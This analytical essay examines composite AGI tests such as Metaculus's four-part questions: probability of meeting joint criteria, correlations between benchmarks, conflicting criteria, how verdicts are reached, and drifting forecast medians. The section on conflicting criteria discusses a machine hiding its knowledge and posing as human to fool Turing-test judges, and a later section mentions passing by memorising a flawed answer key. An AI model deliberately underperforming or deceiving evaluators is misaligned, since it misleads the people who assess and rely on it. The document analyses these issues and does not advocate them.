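The Turing test gives some protection, because the judge can ask about anything and may notice that the model has become worse at ordinary subjects. Adding a task that the organisers reveal only on the day of the test would be a more direct remedy, in line with Chollet's advice.

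### The latest of four dates

Suppose criterion *i* is first met by some system on date Dᵢ, and let J be the first date on which one system meets all four. Then

J ≥ max(D₁, D₂, D₃, D₄)

because a system that meets everything must also meet the criterion that took longest. J can be later than all four dates. The language model that passed 90% on WinoGrande in 2021, for example, couldn't play Montezuma's Revenge. Its success settled the date for one criterion without producing a candidate for the whole test.

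Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four criteria an 80% chance of being met by 2030. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all four are met is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Depending on how the outcomes are related, that chance could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. It is 20% if at most one criterion can fail, because the four 20% chances of failure then add up to 80%. It is 80% if the four criteria can only be met or missed together.

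The same reasoning applies to dates. Suppose the forecaster's median date for each criterion is 2030, meaning that it is as likely to be met by then as not. With four independent criteria, the chance that all are met by 2030 is only 1 in 16. The median for the last of the four is the date by which each one has a probability *p* of being met, where

p⁴ = 1/2, so p ≈ 0.84

Suppose a forecaster treats four criteria as independent and gives each a 50% chance of being met by 2030 and an 84% chance by 2037. The chance that all four will be met by 2037 is then about 50% (0.84^4), so the median date for the last one is 2037, seven years later than the median for each criterion alone. With ten criteria, the median date for the last one would be the year by which each has a 93% chance of being met.

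These calculations concern four separate achievements, possibly by four systems. The chance that one system has met all four criteria by a given date cannot be higher than the chance that each has been met by some system, and it may be lower.

### How much correlation helps

Real forecasts are rarely independent. A fall in investment would slow progress on exams, games and conversation together, while a better training method might speed up all three. The next table shows the chance of meeting all four criteria at different levels of correlation, if each has an 80% chance on its own. It assumes that the underlying scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of criteria is equally correlated.

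| Correlation | Chance of meeting all four |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 70% |
| 1 | 80% |

A system is much more likely to meet every criterion if the criteria are strongly correlated than if they are independent. But even with a correlation of 0.9, the chance of meeting every criterion is ten percentage points lower than the chance of meeting a single criterion. This gap disappears only when the criteria are almost perfectly correlated.

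### One factor behind many benchmarks

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

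Researchers can also look for a common factor, a single number for each model that predicts its scores on all the benchmarks. They then measure how much of the variation between models it explains. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, reports 75%. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Among people, a common factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation on mental tests.

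Some of this agreement is due to time. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any benchmark, so scores on different benchmarks will correlate in a sample that covers many years. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the common factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Time therefore explains only a small part of the result, although the sample was small, at 19 models.

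The common factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks between models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the following six months, and 64% after models trained to reason at length appeared, though the last figure comes from only four models.

Krakauer also found that, after he removed the common factor, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. The method almost guarantees an average near this value. The five benchmarks contribute nearly equally to the common factor, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. If five equally variable quantities always add up to zero, their average correlation is −1/4. The average is therefore not evidence that models trade one ability for another, though the pattern among individual pairs might be.

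*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, supports the general picture. It analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. A strong general factor plus a smaller separate factor for each benchmark best described the results. The general factor rose reliably with model size, while most of the separate factors barely changed.

Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by the general factor alone. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 10%, but only one stayed in the top 1%. The first system to pass a composite test will probably come from the very top of the range, where the general factor is least helpful for predicting which system does best on a given task.

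### Why the factor exists

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the common factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Scores would rise together under either explanation.

If one ability underlies performance on every criterion in a composite test, progress on exams and coding should eventually bring success at an unusual criterion too, such as playing the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge. But if developers have to build each ability separately, a model may not learn the game until someone decides it is worth the effort, and few customers need a model that can play it.

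Epoch's data also show a weaker second factor, which is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on this factor do well at tasks that involve using a computer, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch calls it "Claudiness" because versions of Anthropic's Claude have the five highest scores. This fits Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on coding agents. But the factor is only borderline significant, and Epoch doesn't consider it strong evidence.

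### Abilities outside the common factor

Researchers found the common factor mainly in written and coding benchmarks. Adding another such benchmark to a composite test usually changes the result little, because most systems that pass the rest will pass it too. But a criterion that depends on other abilities can decide the result. For example, if three written criteria each have a 99% chance of being met and assembling a model car has a 50% chance, the chance of meeting all four is between 47% and 50%, however the criteria are correlated.

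Robotics seems to be a case like this. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the same small addition to each of nine models that handle both images and text, then trained them to control simulated robots in tasks such as picking up a spoon or stacking cubes. Starting from one of these models worked better than training from scratch, but the models' general ability poorly predicted how well they controlled a robot. In some environments, the older Kosmos-2 did better than Qwen2.5-VL, a stronger general-purpose model.

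Training the models on related skills, such as pointing to objects or judging depth, didn't reliably improve their control either. The main bottleneck was the part of the model that processes images. The experiment used fairly small models in simulations, so it doesn't show how well a leading commercial model would do at physical assembly. But it is a reason not to infer success at assembly from a high exam score.

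Imitating people also seems to depend partly on something besides general ability. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) sounded no more human than smaller models. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared the grammar and style of seven open models' writing with that of people, and two of the smaller models did relatively well on nearly every kind of text.

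*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that human judges gave linguistic style as the reason for 35% of their verdicts and social or emotional traits for 27%. General ability still helps, since judges will soon identify a model that can't follow a conversation. Above that level, getting better at mathematics doesn't necessarily make a model better at imitating people.

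### Criteria that pull in opposite directions

A machine may do better in a Turing test by hiding knowledge that it would need to show in an exam. Asked for the square root of 7,921, it should answer 89 in an exam, but in a Turing test it may be safer to say "no idea, why?" Adams and colleagues considered the need to fool a judge "peripheral, and even distracting" to the goal of building intelligent machines. They suggested that a modified test could reward rational rather than human-like behaviour.

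*HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) measured what makes a conversation partner seem human, using transcripts from Jones and Bergen's experiments. Short, casual replies without too much explanation were the strongest sign of a human, followed by small typing errors and informal grammar. Admitting ignorance was a weaker sign. Law exam answers written in this style would probably get a failing grade.

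But Hasan and colleagues also found that the conflict isn't absolute. They trained seven open models, with one billion to 72 billion parameters, to show more of these traits. In side-by-side conversations, people more often judged a model trained this way to be human-like, and the training largely preserved performance on other benchmarks. A capable system can behave differently in different settings.

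The system needs to know which setting it is in. This information can go in a prompt, but using a separate prompt for each criterion raises again the question of what counts as one system. If the rules allow only one prompt, the system has to work out for itself whether it is taking an exam or talking to a judge. It cannot always tell from the question, because a judge can also ask exam questions.

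Training a network on a new task can make it lose some of its older abilities, because training changes the same numbers that store them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *M²-VLA* (2026) describes it as a common result of training a vision-language model on robot data. In *From Intention to Execution* (2025), robot models did worse when researchers reworded their instructions, for example by using a negation, even though they were built on models with good language skills.

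It may still be possible to combine the abilities. In the same study, the model that coped best with changes to the action words had also practised general vision and language tasks during its robot training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that retraining the language part mattered less for robot control than retraining the vision part, so developers may be able to leave more of the language part unchanged. They could also have an unchanged language model direct a separate robot controller, but the judges might count this as two systems.

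Some evidence suggests a similar conflict between purely written tasks. Hardy and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions was associated with higher scores on an instruction-following factor and lower scores on a separate "soft reasoning" factor, which involves drawing conclusions from stories. This suggests a trade-off but doesn't prove one, because the loss was much less consistent than the gain and the study compared existing models instead of retraining the same one in different ways.

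### Capable systems that fail by bad luck

Even a system that has all the abilities may not pass all the tests. Suppose such a system passes each of four tests 95% of the time. If the tests' errors are independent, it passes all four only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the time. For it to pass all four 95% of the time, it would have to pass each test about 98.7% of the time.

People would have the same problem. On the earlier figures, a typical person has an 82% chance of meeting the Winograd criterion and a 69% chance of winning the Loebner silver medal. The chance of doing both is about 57%, and the exam and video game criteria would lower it further.

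Repeating the tests helps, but it also gives weak systems more chances to pass. The table compares a system that passes each test 95% of the time with one that passes each test 20% of the time by luck, assuming all attempts are independent.

| Attempts allowed at each test | Capable system passes all four | Weak system passes all four |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 0.2% |
| Three | More than 99.9% | 5.7% |

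A test that requires a system to meet every criterion is good at excluding systems that would pass by luck, but it is prone to rejecting capable ones. Organisers can reduce both kinds of error by making the test for each criterion longer, which is usually better than letting developers retry a short one until they succeed.

### A joint test inside the Turing test

An adversarial Turing test is also a joint test, because the machine has to cope with every subject the judge may raise. Suppose there are 50 subjects, and the machine has an independent 98% chance of being good enough at each one. The chance that it has no weak subject is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, which is also the chance that a judge who can always find a weak subject if there is one would find nothing wrong. If the judge instead picked eight subjects at random, that chance would rise to 85%.

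This helps explain why *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* rates the conversation as the hardest of the four criteria. The other three each have a known subject, so a developer can work on that subject until the system is good enough. To prepare for a skilled judge, a developer has to remove weaknesses in every subject people talk about.

The Turing test conversation also overlaps with the other criteria. Judges in the Loebner contest asked programs Winograd-style pronoun questions, and a machine that reliably passed expert questioning would probably handle those too. A judge could also set a school mathematics problem. The conversation is less likely to cover long video-game sessions, and a typed conversation can't include building a car.

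### When the joint test is not harder

If passing one criterion guarantees passing the others, the joint test is only as hard as that criterion. For example, a test that requires someone to swim both 100 metres and 50 metres is no harder than one that requires only the 100 metres. This is also roughly true when one criterion is much harder than the rest, as in the example with a 50% chance of assembling the car. The other criteria may still help to catch mistakes, but they hardly affect the forecast.

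The joint test also takes no longer than the slowest separate test if each new system keeps all its predecessor's abilities and adds to them. Suppose one company's models meet the exam criterion in 2025, the game criterion in 2027 and the conversation criterion in 2028. If the later models lose no abilities, the 2028 model meets all three criteria, and J is 2028, the latest of the separate dates. This is more likely when developers improve one general-purpose model than when different companies build a specialist for each task.

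The joint requirement also adds little difficulty when a system clears each threshold by a wide margin. If a system has a 99.9% chance of passing each of four tests, it has at least a 99.6% chance of passing all four, however the results are correlated. The joint requirement matters most while systems are still close to the thresholds.

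## Deciding whether a composite test has been passed

A system can be good enough to meet every criterion without having passed, because someone has to test it and someone has to accept the result. Cumulative resolution is the point at which both have happened for all the criteria. Unlike a school exam, Metaculus's two four-part questions have no board that sets a date, marks the work and publishes the results. The questions describe what a system must do, and other people have to show that one has done it.

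### Three routes to a verdict

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the full text of the weaker question as it stood in March 2023. The question resolves if someone directly demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or if developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet them. If people disagree about a system, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it. In the stronger question, copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a committee vote is a third way to resolve the question, and the first of the three to produce a result decides it. The committee could therefore accept a system that nobody has demonstrated, even if its developers have not claimed that it meets the criteria.

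A demonstration gives the best evidence, but nobody is obliged to provide one. For the weaker question, an organiser would need to test the same system with judges and human foils for the Turing test, images of an SAT paper, a robust set of Winograd sentences and up to 100 hours of the 1980s game Montezuma's Revenge. Developers tend to publish results that interest customers or researchers, few of whom care how much of that game a model can explore. A developer could also run all four tests repeatedly in private and publish only the pass.

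A statement from the developers is much easier to obtain. The developers also know what is in the training data, which matters for the SAT criterion. But they have a commercial interest in the answer, and the rules don't explain what makes a statement credible. If a company announces that its new model meets all four criteria but publishes only an exam score and a video of the game, someone has to decide whether to take its word for the other two.

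A developer's silence is also hard to interpret. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and the question resolved as "no". But a company can avoid calling a model AGI even if it meets four fairly modest criteria.

A vote can settle disputed cases, but its reliability depends on how independent the voters are. If three people each judge a system correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If the two experts always agree with the author who chose them, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The author must choose them in good faith, but he could do so and still pick two people who share his idea of what counts as a unified system.

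The answer to both questions is the date on which someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, not the date of the verdict. If a company presents a system in March and the committee accepts it in November, the answer is March. A qualifying system could therefore already be public while people are still forecasting when it will arrive.

### Three criteria, three models

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who studies AI, reportedly wrote on X that AI had met three of the weaker question's four criteria. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that he returned to the claim in March, citing a post by Stefan Schubert.

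Three results from three models can't meet a requirement for a single system. Each result also has problems of its own.

The evidence for GPT-4.5 is Jones and Bergen's experiment, in which judges chose it over a real person in 73% of five-minute games. Metaculus requires a test of the type that would win the Loebner silver prize, which its administrators have said they take to mean "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges". They inferred this from old Loebner transcripts in which judges asked the programs Winograd questions. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a Loebner final includes a total of 100 minutes of questioning, all by expert judges. Jones and Bergen's judges were not experts and typically sent each partner about four messages.

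GPT-4.5 would probably have passed under the Loebner rule alone. If it fooled each of four judges 73% of the time, it would fool at least two of them 94% of the time. It would be more likely to fail than to pass only if better judges brought its rate below about 39%, and it is unknown whether they could. With only the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 scored 36% even against Jones and Bergen's judges, so the result might also depend on whether the organisers allowed a persona.

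A trader on Manifold, discussing a market that requires a test of at least two hours, acknowledged that Jones and Bergen's test was much too short but called it strong evidence that AI could pass the full test or soon would. It is reasonable to use such evidence in a forecast, but deciding that a system has passed requires an actual pass on the full test.

The Winograd claim looks wrong. GPT-4 scored only 87.5% on WinoGrande, so the older and weaker GPT-3 is unlikely to have reached the required 90%.

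Blockchain.News describes the SAT criterion as "75% SAT performance", but the threshold is the 75th percentile of students. GPT-4 seems to have cleared this easily, since the article puts it in the 90th percentile. But the article doesn't mention that the score counts only if the model worked from images of the pages and, in the March 2023 wording, had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.

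Mollick may have meant only that these three tasks are no longer hard for AI, which is probably true. In notes from the GPT-4 era, Matuschak was already fairly confident that a specially fine-tuned GPT-4 could meet the first three criteria by itself. He thought it was too slow for Montezuma's Revenge, but would probably be fast enough with a dedicated machine and very short commands. The rules allow the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, so an organiser might let a slow model pause the game between moves.

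Nobody appears to have published a full set of results for such a model. OpenAI has also withdrawn GPT-4.5, so outsiders can no longer give it the other three tests.

### Criteria that go out of date

The weaker question opened in January 2020, after the last Loebner contest, but its Turing criterion is still usable because Metaculus requires only a test of the same type. A narrower question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), opened two years after the contest ended. Its five forecasters gave a median date of July 2031, and Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous about a month after opening it. Another question, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had 791 forecasters and closed at 60%, but it was still unresolved in December 2024.

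Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can make a threshold impossible to reach without memorising the wrong answers. In the earlier example of an MMLU subject with 30% of its answer key wrong, a system that gives every correct answer scores 70% and fails, while one that memorised the key from contaminated training data scores 100% and passes. A score well above 70% should make the examiners suspicious, but only if they know about the mistakes.

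The automatic checks in APPS can cause the same problem. If they rejected correct programs for 12% of the problems, a system that solved every problem would score 88% and miss the 90% threshold. The organisers could correct the benchmark, but the test would then differ slightly from the one people had been forecasting.

The March 2023 text limits how many SAT exams can be in a model's training data. Outsiders can't check whether a model meets this limit, and most current models probably wouldn't. The limit may no longer apply, because another version in circulation requires images of the exam pages but doesn't restrict SAT exams in the training data. Without the limit, a good commercial model could qualify on its exam score alone, although it might remember some of the answers. Examiners could prevent this by using an exam written after the model's training ended, but strictly that wouldn't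 count, because Metaculus specifies an exam from around 2015 to 2020.

The minimum score for each MMLU subject, which the copy on Manifold includes, is a similar case. Without it, the averages that developers have already published might be enough to settle the criterion, even for a model that knew almost nothing about one subject. Removing either condition would also make older forecasts harder to compare with new ones, because people would have been predicting different things.

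Turing tests have become harder to hold since 2020 because developers often train chatbots to say that they are AI systems. A commenter on Manifold points out that a system trained to be truthful is easy to unmask, because the judge only has to ask. An organiser would need a version that will pose as human, which the developer might not want to provide. Someone would also have to decide whether that version was the same system that took the exam.

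### A date that stayed two years away

The table shows median forecasts for the two Metaculus questions. Forecasters as a group thought each question's criteria were as likely to be met before its median date as after it.

| Date of forecast | Weaker question | Time remaining | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 5–6 years | 2040 |
| 2023 | 2026 | 2–3 years | October 2031 |
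| Around the start of 2025 | December 2026 | About 2 years | – |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 21 months | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | Nearly 2 years | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months | November 2030 |

Early on, the stronger question's median moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in a year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

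At the start of 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for the weaker question was about two years away. It was about as far away on Anthony's question page that October and in July 2026, so the expected date kept moving later even though models improved a great deal during this time.

Some of this movement happens automatically when a date passes without a result. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before 28 December 2025, 50% to dates before 2 May 2027, and 75% to dates before 9 May 2030. If no system announced by 28 December 2025 qualifies, someone who otherwise keeps the same forecast has to discard the first quarter of it. Half of the remaining 75% is 37.5%, so the new median is the date that originally had a 62.5% chance before it. That date falls between about August and November 2028, depending on how one interpolates between the known points. The median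 is then more than a year later, although the forecaster has not become less optimistic about AI.

For late July 2026, the same calculation, which accounts only for the passing of time, gives a median of about May or June 2029. The actual median was August 2028, so forecasters had become more optimistic.

Earlier, in 2023, Metaculus forecasters had given a 25% chance that a system would meet the criteria by July 2024, which *On the Loebner Silver Prize* described as hard to imagine. The question remained open after that date.

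The delay may have other causes. Forecasters may have expected capable systems but doubted that anyone would test one properly. Some may have answered the question in the title at first, then read the criteria more closely. Or forecasters may have become less confident that a system would meet a particular criterion, most likely the game.

Metaculus could investigate these explanations with a few more questions. It could ask when a system would pass if someone paid for the full set of tests. A large gap between that date and the existing forecast would mean that forecasters expected a long wait for someone to run the tests. Separate forecasts for the four criteria would show whether one of them was making the forecast date later. Comparing recent forecasts with ones that people hadn't updated for a year would show how much the median depended on old forecasts.

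From October 2025 to July 2026, the stronger question's median moved eight months earlier, while the weaker question's moved ten months later. General pessimism about AI would have made both medians later. The passing of time would produce this difference, because the stronger question's lower quartile was October 2028, still far in the future. But so would an obstacle that affects only the weaker question, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

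Both medians then moved much earlier. In a copy of Metaculus's question list dated 26 October 2026, they are 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030, and neither question has resolved. GPT-6 Astra had learned nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's hidden games the month before, which may have made forecasters more confident about the Atari criterion, though Astra's release could also have changed their minds for other reasons.

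The lower quartile for the weaker question in that copy is 23 September 2026, about a month before the copy's date, so forecasters were giving a roughly 25% chance to dates that had already passed. They may have thought a committee might later accept a system that was already public, or the figure may reflect old forecasts that nobody had updated.

### Different forecasters, different tests

Other groups have given very different dates for similar tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, which it later described in a post with Rose Hadshar. Participants forecast when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve APPS problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours. The median date was 2046 among experts and 2060 among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions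 in earlier tournaments.

When the tournament closed at the end of October 2022, the median for Metaculus's stronger question was 2040. The two sets of requirements are almost the same, except that Metaculus has the model car in place of the video game. The car is probably harder, so the wording can't explain why Metaculus forecasters expected success 20 years before the superforecasters did. The two groups must have had very different views about AI. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its participants hadn't seen much of the later progress.

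The participants evidently did not regard the four-part test as equivalent to AGI. Superforecasters' median date for the test was 2060, but in a survey after the tournament they gave only a 13% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that had an equally profound effect on the world. The two groups of respondents were not identical, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

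The tournament also included a question that would be much simpler to resolve, which was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050, and experts 45.5%. Resolving the question would not require running a benchmark, but the result would depend on one person's opinion.

Forecasts for long Turing tests vary as well. In January 2023, Samotsvety gave a 31% chance that a system would pass its adversarial test by 2030, and 63% by 2050. In February 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when a system would pass Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test was December 2028. By October it had moved to May 2029, and Metaculus had not resolved the question. Only four more people joined the forecast in those eight months, bringing the total to 175, so the median may have been slow to reflect new results.

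At the end of October 2025, the 525 forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question about the Kurzweil–Kapor bet gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. The question stays open until the end of 2029. Traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him a 60% chance in July 2025. That market pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so a delay or dispute could affect it more than the Metaculus question.

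Metaculus forecasters thought it about as likely as not that some system would pass Barnett's test by May 2029. Yet they gave an 85% chance of a pass in the bet by the end of that year, even though the bet has equally long interviews and a stricter pass rule. Barnett's test does require all its judges to be experts, which the bet does not. The bet also has an administrator and a planned final session, whereas nobody is responsible for holding Barnett's test. If this difference in organisation explains most of the gap between the forecasts, the forecast for Barnett's test depends as much on whether anyone will organise it as on what machines will be able to do.
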